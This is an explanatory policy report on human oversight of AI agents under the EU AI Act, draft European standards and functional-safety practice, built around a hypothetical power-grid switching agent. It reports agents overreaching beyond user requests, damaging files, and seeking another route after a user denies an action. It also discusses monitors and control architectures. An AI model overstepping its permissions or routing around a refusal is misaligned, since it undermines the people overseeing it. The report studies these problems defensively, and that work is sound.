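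A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to fill in some of this detail. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) contains the May 2026 version, which begins with the concept of an event and ties the general requirements to levels of traceability. Its table of contents includes events that may indicate a substantial modification and a requirement to keep reassessing which events to log. Reassessment matters for agents because a provider that decides which events to log before release may not anticipate which actions will turn out to be important.

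Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26 the deployer, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. By comparison, the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Suppose the agent changes its preferred relay settings slightly every week for a year. An operator that kept only six months of logs would have no record of the original settings. It could be in breach, since six months is a minimum and this system's purpose seems to call for longer, but the Act leaves that judgement to the companies. Another gap arises when a third company runs the underlying language model on its own servers, because the most informative records may then be outside the control of both the provider and the deployer.

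### Korea's shorter rule

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires human oversight but describes it in far less detail than the EU AI Act. Article 34 lists human management and supervision among the measures that businesses must take for "high-impact" AI, along with risk management, explanations, user protection and documentation. The statute leaves the details to a presidential decree and ministry guidance. It does not list abilities like the five in Article 14(4) of the EU Act, and it does not mention a stop control. But its high-impact fields include the safe operation of nuclear facilities, which the EU's infrastructure category leaves out. A Korean supplier of AI for a nuclear plant may therefore have a statutory oversight duty that its European competitor lacks under the AI Act.

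### The draft standard on human oversight

In Europe, the details are supposed to come from prEN 18229-3, the draft standard on human oversight. AESIA's guide of December 2025 and VDE's summary of February 2026 place oversight in part 1, with logging and transparency, but the committee has since divided the material. In March 2026 the Serbian standards body registered a new part 3, which ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists as "Transparency and human oversight". By May, part 1 covered only logging, and the August draft of part 3 covers only human oversight.

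DIN, the German standards institute, sells this draft for 105.20 euros and upwards but publishes the contents list free of charge. The list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows three categories of oversight measure:

- **Retrospective review.** A person examines what the system has done. For the network agent, an engineer might go through the night's switching operations the next morning.
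- **Alert-triggered intervention.** The system, or a separate monitor, calls a person when something needs attention.
- **Continuous monitoring.** A person follows the system while it works.

Retrospective review counts as oversight even though it comes too late to prevent a power cut. AESIA's other running example, an insulin pump, relies partly on such review, since doctors receive information that lets them check whether the doses are having the right effect. But given the purpose stated in Article 14(2), a provider could hardly rely on review alone where the first failure may kill someone.

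None of the three categories corresponds neatly to approving each action or to setting limits in advance, two of the jobs described in section 1. Approval appears in the clauses on biometric identification. One of these covers technical measures to prevent unreviewed identification outputs, and another covers the reviewers' independence. Limits set in advance may be covered by the risk-management clauses or by a separate risk-management standard.

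The draft also lists four functions through which a designated person can intervene. The first three come from Article 14(4)(d) and the last from 14(4)(e), and they differ in when a person can use them. To *disregard* an output, the engineer ignores the agent's recommendation, which is possible only if the agent waits for her before acting. To *override* it, she substitutes her own decision. To *reverse* it, she undoes what the agent has already done, for example by closing the switch again. This restores the power, but a hospital may already have spent hours without it. A *safe state transition* moves the system into a condition where it no longer threatens harm.

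Other clauses cover "overload and conflict", testing for automation bias, and limits on the residual risk that a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. The clause on residual risk could matter a lot, because without one a provider might respond to every problem by just adding to the instructions. No heading mentions agents. The clauses on all four intervention functions fit on pages 22 and 23, while those on biometric identification alone take up pages 24 to 26.

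According to DIN, the public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result by early December. The first standard the Commission cited under the AI Act was a different one, EN 18286 on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the announcement to 19 October, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives providers a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. That presumption does not extend to Article 14.

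ISO/IEC 42105, an international document on the same subject, was open for comment until February 2026. But DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes it as guidance, so it is unlikely to support a presumption either.

The process for drafting the European standards is disputed. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the responsible committee's members come largely from industry, and that few academics or civil society groups take part, often because they lack the resources. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request seems reasonable, since a standard may determine how many seconds an engineer has to prevent an accident.

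### When a person is too slow

A person can prevent harm only if every step from the alert to the safe state finishes before the harm occurs. Article 14 does not mention this problem, but the draft's headings "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" concern it.

Suppose a fault in the network agent leads to harm after 30 seconds. The system takes 5 seconds to alert the engineer, she takes 20 to understand what is wrong, and acting and reaching a safe state takes another 10. The total is 35 seconds, so the harm occurs 5 seconds before the system is safe. The engineer cannot prevent it even if the stop button works and she makes no mistakes.

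The provider could try to shorten the chain. The alert takes 5 seconds and the action takes 10, so the engineer has at most 15 seconds to understand the problem. A better display might make that possible under good conditions, but it would leave no margin for delay. Alternatively, the operator could instruct her to stop the agent at every alert and investigate afterwards. The chain would then take about 15 seconds, but this works only if stopping is always safe and false alarms are rare enough that she keeps following the instruction.

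If neither solution is reliable, something other than a person has to prevent the harm. The obvious replacement is an automatic safety function that responds to the same signal and brings the system to a safe state without waiting for anyone. With the figures above, it would finish within 15 seconds of the fault. If no such function is feasible, the provider can require the agent to get approval before any action that could lead to this kind of fault, so that the engineer can assess the action before the 30 seconds begin, or it can remove the action from the agent's permitted tasks.

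An automatic shutdown is not itself oversight by a natural person. Its legal basis is mainly Article 9, which requires controls for risks that design cannot eliminate, and Article 15, which mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Article 14 still applies to the tasks left to people. The engineer must be able to see that the shutdown occurred, find out why, and decide whether the agent may restart.

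The drafters included a clause on infeasibility, which suggests that they expect providers to sell systems in which no person can intervene in time. A strict clause would require an automatic safeguard in every such case, whereas a lenient one would accept a written explanation of why intervention is impossible, which would not protect the people on the affected lines.

### Does Article 14 suit agents?

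Gardhouse and colleagues raise a broader objection. They think that Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over AI agents. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Article 14(4) requires providers to enable people to monitor and interpret a system, and to override, reverse or stop it.
2. People can do these things only if they can follow the relevant behaviour in real time, and if halting or reversing the system's actions is technically feasible.
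3. With AI agents, one or both of these conditions often fail.
4. Providers of agents will therefore often be unable to establish the control that Article 14(4) requires.

To support the third premise, they point out that agents work at superhuman speed and scale, sometimes alongside other agents, and that nobody fully understands how agents reach decisions. The agent's provider may know little more than its customers, because the Act does not require the maker of the underlying model to disclose enough detail for close oversight. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a risk but, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, does not discuss emergency stops or other specific means of controlling agents.

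A 2025 experiment illustrates another difficulty. The AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending business in its office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and had lost money by the end of the month. Gardhouse and colleagues, who describe the experiment, stress that Claude's failures did not consist of a single wrong output. An overseer who judged each sale separately might have found little to override. Article 14(4)(d) refers to overriding "the output", which suits a single medical diagnosis better than a month of small decisions.

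Their case on stopping and reversing is weaker. They argue that a kill-switch requires someone to anticipate the events that should trigger it, which is often impossible when an agent works in novel situations. That is true of an automatic trigger, but an engineer with a stop button only needs to notice that something is wrong. With a manual stop, the objection therefore depends on whether she can follow what the agent is doing, which is the other half of the second premise.

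They also argue that rollback (a return to an earlier state) may be impossible after an irreversible action. This is correct, but the Act requires that people can "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and the "or" allows a provider to meet this requirement without reversal. For example, if the agent waits for approval before disconnecting a hospital, the engineer can override the decision before the agent carries it out.

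A natural reply to this argument is that the duty is based on risk. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks and the level of autonomy, and overseers must be given the required abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Nannini and colleagues take a similar position, holding that the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle, although applying it to them needs separate analysis. But they also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. On this view, if no one can oversee an agent, the fault lies with the product and the provider is not allowed to sell it.

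The reply is stronger than it first appears, but it uses proportionality in two ways that can conflict. Greater risk and autonomy call for more oversight, while technical difficulty may make a given measure seem disproportionate. When an agent is both dangerous and hard to follow, paragraphs 3 and 4 do not establish which consideration prevails. Paragraph 1 probably gives priority to risk and autonomy, because it requires effective oversight and makes no exception for systems that are difficult to oversee. Until a court or a harmonised standard confirms this, a provider can argue the opposite.

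If paragraph 1 does prevail, the provider of the network agent can still comply by limiting what the agent does without a person. It could, for instance, require approval before the agent disconnects a line, or deny it access to the protective relay. The operator would then lose some of the autonomy it paid for. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that oversight in general can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work without people.

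## Whether people can do what the rules assume

If the network agent must wait for approval before disconnecting a line, the district's power supply depends on how well the engineer judges each request. She prevents a harmful action only if she notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, has the time and authority to intervene, and does the right thing. Even if each of these four conditions held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, she would prevent only about 66% of harmful actions.

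Researchers distinguish several ways in which this can go wrong:

- **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a system's output when other available evidence should raise doubts.
- **Loss of vigilance** is a decline in attention over time, typically while almost nothing goes wrong.
- **Overload** occurs when a system produces more than a person can properly examine.
- **Loss of skill**, or deskilling, is a decline in a person's own ability because the system has taken over the work that kept her in practice.

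These problems need different remedies. Hiring a second engineer reduces overload, for example, but both engineers may still trust the agent too much.

### Noticing the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed the error in only 28 of 71 cases (39%), although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking the engineer whether she is sure would therefore be a poor way to find out whether she has overlooked something.

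The experiment also provides some evidence on vigilance. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if a single success can undo most of the effect of a visible failure, an agent that works correctly for weeks will give the engineer little reason to stay alert.

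The best-known accident of this kind happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. An automated driving system controlled the car while an operator sat behind the wheel to monitor it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once a collision was imminent, and relied on the operator to intervene. It had also deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

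The operator had been looking down towards her mobile phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", and found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or taken effective measures against it. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test vehicles to one safety driver, while other companies used two.

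### Understanding it

An engineer who looks at every request may still not understand what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and identifies user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, the network agent's prompt could list switch numbers without mentioning that a hospital will lose one of its two supply lines.

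Expertise seems to help. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of electricity networks, the operator should choose overseers who know the network well, even if they have hardly used the agent.

That knowledge may fade once the agent does most of the work. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, in which Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for marking possible polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system's introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning,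 reports that across 1,443 examinations, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not assign examinations at random, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain part of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, which is not a significant difference. The seven less experienced doctors did not get worse either.

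Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be real but temporary. That would not help the network operator much, because its engineer, like the Polish doctors, keeps working with AI. The agent does most of the work, and she takes over only now and then. She would also get less practice than either group of doctors, who still carried out every examination themselves.

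### Having enough time

Users often stop reviewing when they are overloaded. In 80 of the file-damage reports, users had switched on automatic approval because they might otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both regard this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to induce it.

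People can miss an AI agent's overreach even when their workload is manageable. In a controlled experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, spending about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or 8 seconds each. Some of their approvals may have been sensible, since one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of them allowed.

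Suppose the network agent proposes 600 actions an hour and a proper review takes 40 seconds. One engineer working without breaks can review 90 of them, or 15%, so reviewing them all would take seven engineers. Suppose also that 6 of the 600 actions are harmful, and that the engineer stops 60% of the harmful actions she reviews, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment. With only one engineer, the operator has three main options.

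| Arrangement | Share reviewed | Harmful actions stopped, out of 6 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reviews a random sample of 90 | 15% | About 0.5 | Most harmful actions go through unseen |
| Software selects the 90 riskiest actions | 15% | 3, if the software selects 5 of the 6 | Safety depends on the ranking |
| The agent slows down to 90 actions an hour | 100% | 3.6 | An hour's work takes 6 hours 40 minutes |

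Random sampling prevents very little harm. It is useful mainly for estimating how often the agent errs, because the sample includes at least one of the six harmful actions in about 62% of hours.

Risk-ranking looks much better, since it stops nearly as many harmful actions as full review without slowing the agent. But the software can misjudge which actions are risky. Yan also tested a language model that sorted software tools by their possible consequences. In a simulation where users had banned a category of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Even when the software ranks actions correctly, people can make the wrong decision. For another group in the experiment, a model chose which actions to refer to the participants. It referred all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of them.

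Slowing the agent gives up most of the speed the operator paid for. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, see this problem as structural, because reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, but people who review only broad patterns may recognise a harm too late to prevent it. They propose that people also set limits in advance, an approach that a later section examines.

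The table probably overstates how well the engineer would do. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, but only one in a hundred is harmful here, and people who almost never find an error are likely to look less carefully. She could review 450 actions an hour by spending only 8 seconds on each, but at that pace Yan's participants let 40% of the overreach through.

### Having the authority and acting correctly

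An overseer with plenty of time may still override the wrong decisions. The Joint Research Centre tested this in a hiring and lending experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI, which favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

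Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, but those who used the generic AI favoured men. A warning about the system's bias was therefore not enough to make people correct for it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, and some overrode the fair AI in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences. The network engineer could make the same kind of mistake by rejecting a correct switching plan and causing the power cut.

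Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants showed that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and that they were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The group was small and made up of volunteers, but the problem is familiar from most workplaces. The engineer may have formal authority to stop the agent, but she will hesitate to use it if her manager complains about every unnecessary stop.

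Refusing an agent's request may not settle the matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a user denies a request. If the engineer refuses to let the agent open one switch, it may propose a different switching sequence that cuts off the same street. She then has to recognise that the new request would have the effect she already rejected.

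### Green's objection, and who takes the blame

Unreliable oversight might still seem better than none. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that it can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot perform this oversight reliably.
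3. The condition nevertheless makes the algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to improve or reject.
4. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the person who was supposed to catch the error.
5. Oversight policies therefore legitimise flawed systems and weaken accountability for them.

The third step is the hardest to establish, because an agency might have adopted the same tool even without a human overseer. The step is most convincing where oversight replaces other safeguards, as in the US exemption for clinical software. The objection applies less to the AI Act, because the Act requires human oversight in addition to other safeguards.

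Green wants institutions to bear the burden instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and this justification would then need public approval through democratic review. A private network operator has no obvious equivalent of democratic review, but it could produce the evidence.

The Tempe crash illustrates the fourth step. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and inadequate safety culture contributed. The board does not assign legal blame. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator and not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Some writers call an overseer in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision.

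The operator could have watched the road, so she is an imperfect example of someone blamed for a failure she couldn't prevent. But Uber had let a pedestrian's life depend on one person's attention during a monotonous task. The case for blaming the overseer is much weaker when even an attentive person would be too slow, as with the fault in the previous section that led to harm after 30 seconds.

Baum and colleagues tie responsibility to the opportunity to take precautions. In their view, whoever sets the terms on which an agent acts must answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault. Under a similar principle, the managers who decided on the staffing and the braking design would have to answer questions about Tempe. This seems fairer and more useful than starting with the operator, because those managers could have changed the conditions that made her inattention so dangerous.

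### Can better design and training fix this?

Defenders of human oversight can still point out that people catch many errors. Yan's participants stopped 60% of the overreach, all of which would have gone through without them, while allowing 94% of the actions the task required. The Parliament Magazine gives other examples, including drivers who took over from their automated cars in time and child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. These successes justify having a human overseer, but not relying on one alone where a single missed error could kill someone.

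Better interfaces could help people understand what they are approving. A prompt could show the effect of an action instead of the command, and state whether the action can be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Amazon's agent platform, which lets a developer choose between a simple confirmation and a handover in which the person can change the details of the action. Clearer information is worth providing, but it does not seem to be enough. Yan's prompts already described each action in plain language, and participants still approved much of the overreach. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine, people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

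The results for training are more encouraging. Halfway through the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received this feedback, so practice alone may explain part of the improvement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends regular work without AI to maintain skills, rotation between tasks to limit fatigue, and overseers who do not benefit from the outputs they approve. The network operator might, for example, schedule a weekly shift in which engineers switch the network by hand. The operator would lose some of the agent's efficiency, but its engineers would be better prepared to take over.

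The most important reply is to test the overseer and the system together. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, argues that if tests show that human oversight fails to prevent harm, nobody should rely on it. A test has to count the errors people catch, because how busy they look is a poor guide. In the coding experiment, participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the time without typing, presumably because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The operator could plant errors in a simulator, much as the Spanish guide to Article 14 suggests. If its engineers caught 60 out of 100, their true detection rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%, and the provider would know how much of the risk it had to remove by other means.

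### What the legal texts take into account

The legal texts address automation bias more directly than the other findings. Both Article 14 and the draft European standard on human oversight cover it. The draft also covers overload, but the Act does not limit how many decisions one person may have to review. An authority could reasonably interpret the "necessary support" that deployers must give overseers under Article 26 to include enough time, but this is not explicit in the article.

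Neither article mentions that attention and skill can decline. An operator that trained its engineers thoroughly in the first year could argue that it had complied, even if they had hardly switched a line by hand since. Article 14 warns against relying too much on a system but not against relying on it too little, although the Commission's own researchers found that some professionals did the latter. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) expresses the hope that these results will inform future standards, so the committees may still address underreliance.

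The Act does not expressly require the provider's documented assessment of its oversight measures to include a trial measuring how many errors people catch. There is a good argument that it requires one implicitly, because a provider can hardly know whether people can "effectively" oversee the agent without watching them try. If authorities adopt this interpretation, they could reject an assessment that shows only that the stop button works.

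## Safety functions that do not wait for a person

If tests show that the network engineer misses too many errors or reacts too late, something other than a person has to remove the remaining risk. Engineers faced this problem in chemical plants and on railways long before anyone used AI there. They added a separate system, much simpler than the one that runs the process, which detects one particular danger and brings the process to a safe state by itself. For example, when a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay senses the abnormal current and disconnects the line within a fraction of a second, without waiting for anyone in the control room to decide.

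Engineers call this approach functional safety. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, which has offshoots for machinery and the process industry, as *AI at work* (2021) explains. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, reproduces the standard's definition of a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". On the network, a relay addresses one such event, a fault current. It won't stop the agent from cutting off the wrong district, because a healthy line shows no fault when the agent switches it off.

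Like Article 9 of the AI Act, IEC 61508 puts safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. An automatic shutdown is a protective device, so it ranks above a line in the manual telling the engineer to watch the agent closely, which is only information.

### How reliable a safety function must be

IEC 61508 grades safety functions on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SIL).

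| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour, if in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two middle columns apply to functions that the plant needs at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown.

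Suppose a hazard that could kill someone arises in the network once in 10 years, and the tolerable frequency of such a death is once in 50,000 years. Together, the protective measures must reduce the risk by a factor of 50,000 ÷ 10 = 5,000. If an engineer who answers an alarm reduces it by a factor of 10, an automatic function must reduce it by the remaining factor of 500. That function may fail at most once in 500 demands, a probability of 0.002, which falls within level 2.

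Analysts in the process industry calculate this way: they list the independent layers of protection, give each a credit and multiply the credits. They usually credit an operator who answers an alarm with a factor of at most 10, which assumes that she fails one time in ten. Even that credit requires a clear alarm, a practised response and enough time, often ten minutes or more. For the fault described earlier that leads to harm after 30 seconds, they would give the engineer no credit, so the automatic function would have to provide the full factor of 5,000, which is level 3.

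The experiments on oversight suggest that a factor of 10 is generous for someone who reviews an agent's requests. Yan's participants let through about 40% of an assistant's overreach, which corresponds to a factor of 2.5. With that factor, the automatic function would have to supply 2,000, which is again level 3. The comparison is rough because no alarm alerted Yan's participants to the problem.

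Multiplying the credits is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the engineer's alarm and the automatic shutdown read the same sensor, and the sensor misses the danger one time in 100. Together, the two layers cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of 100, however good the engineer and the shutdown are.

### Why learned models fit this method badly

Some failures are random, such as when a contact wears out. Others are systematic, meaning they come from a design flaw and recur under the same conditions. Software fails only systematically, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability from statistics on how often parts wear out. Instead, they rely on disciplined development, in which they write down what the function must do, trace each requirement to the code and test the result.

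The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the identical Indian edition of TR 5469, explains that a learned model has training data instead of such a specification, so nobody can trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement. Engineers can check the countermeasure for each risk separately in ordinary safety software, but the data they add to correct one dangerous behaviour in a model may change another.

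Testing can fill only part of this gap. Suppose a vendor wants to use a learned model as the level 2 function in the example, with a failure probability of at most 1 in 500. To show this with 95% confidence, the vendor needs about 1,500 tests without a failure, because a model that failed once in 500 times would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real demands arise once in 10 years, so the tests have to be simulations. Running 1,500 simulations is easy, but the result is valid only if they resemble the real emergencies. TR 5469 likewise notes that statistics can provide a confidence interval for a model's error rate but no hard upper bound, and that the interval assumes the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in operation.

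That similarity may not last. A change of season or a replacement sensor with a slightly different voltage can make a model's outputs worse. In an electricity network, every new heat pump and solar roof moves the pattern of loads a little further from the training data. There may be no sign of trouble, since classifiers often produce wrong answers with high confidence. Installing a second copy of the model does not help, because both copies will make the same mistake.

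### Where TR 5469 leaves room for AI

TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It proposes classifying AI by the role it plays and by how far engineers can verify it. The examples in the right-hand column apply these roles, which TR 5469 calls usage levels, to the network.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, with automated decisions | A model that decides when a relay disconnects a line |
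| A2 | Part of such a system, without automated decisions | A model that diagnoses faults inside the relay |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop such a system | A tool that helps engineers write the relay's software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent whose switching makes the relay act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A load forecast on an isolated computer |

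The other question sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, and additional methods can make up the shortfall for Class II. For Class III, nobody knows of a set of methods that would be adequate. The class does not matter at level D, because the safety function works whatever the AI does. Level D is also the only level at which the model may keep learning during operation.

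A large language model probably belongs in Class III, so the provider would want to place the network agent at level D. The agent as described so far does not qualify. Its switching can overload lines and trigger relays, which suggests level C, and its permission to change relay settings arguably raises it to A1. Withdrawing that permission would help, but the provider would still have to prevent the agent's switching from affecting the relays.

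Even specialists can find it hard to tell C from D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. After a leak, the system forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration becomes flammable. If the gas does reach a flammable concentration, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves regardless of the forecast.

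Flehmig and colleagues assign their system to level D because the shutdown is independent. But level C seems more accurate, because the forecast is meant to make shutdowns rarer, and TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The level matters because, as Flehmig and colleagues point out, level D would permit updating the model during operation. In their design, the forecast and the shutdown can also use the same sensor readings, so a broken hydrogen sensor could both mislead the operators and disable the shutdown.

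### A simple monitor around a complex system

TR 5469 describes three architectures for containing an AI component, and designers can combine them. In the first, a monitor watches the component and switches to a simpler non-AI backup when it detects a problem. In the second, sometimes called a safety cage, a conventional function determines which outputs are safe and restricts the AI to them. The third uses several different models and compares or combines their outputs.

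The first two are attractive because engineers can verify the monitor and the backup by established methods, however complex the AI component is. Both are small and have a clear specification. For the network agent, the monitor might check each switching command against fixed limits on current and voltage before the command reaches the equipment.

The provider still has to know how often the agent issues dangerous commands, because each one is a demand on the monitor, and more frequent demands require a more reliable monitor. If the agent causes the hazard in the example once a year instead of once in 10 years, the required risk reduction rises from 5,000 to 50,000. Without any credit for the engineer, the monitor and its backup would then need level 4, which process companies avoid wherever they can.

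The monitor also has to intervene early enough. Suppose a power line must not exceed 80°C, it is heating by 2°C a minute, and the backup needs five minutes to move the load elsewhere. The monitor must intervene by 70°C. If it waits until 79°C, the line will overheat even though it was within its limit when the backup took over. TR 5469 recommends using methods from control theory to calculate the set of conditions from which the system can still stay safe. These sets tend to be narrower than necessary. If the provider makes the limits too narrow, the agent can do little more than imitate the limiter, and the operator loses the benefit it paid for.

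A monitor can enforce only the limits that someone has defined. Limits on temperature and current can be defined, but TR 5469 says that technical supervision may not be feasible for highly complex decisions or for systems that have learned new behaviour. The other option it discusses is a human supervisor, but it warns that people sometimes fail to reduce the risk enough and can add risks of their own. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road takes over from an automated car because she cannot see why it is going so slowly.

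TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to set them because, according to BSI, existing safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively. DIN's project entry for the part on requirements, *Artificial intelligence*, expressly includes non-AI safety functions that keep an AI system safe. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a second part with guidance. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as under development.

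In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, and recommend keeping people responsible and providing fail-safes. The advice is voluntary, but an operator that followed it would find it hard to justify letting a language-model agent change the settings of a protective relay.

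### Being able to take control

Neither a monitor nor an engineer can stop an agent that does not respond to commands. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, requires a controllable system to be able to show its state to a controller and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. The controller can be an authorised person or another external agent, so a system supervised only by software could meet both requirements, but it would not satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act.

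TS 8200 treats taking control and using it as separate steps. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points, such as the switches of a substation, and another takes them over. The transfer need not change anything in the network, but it takes time, and either controller may lack reliable information about the other's condition. If the engineer takes over while the agent is halfway through a sequence, she needs to know which switches it has already moved.

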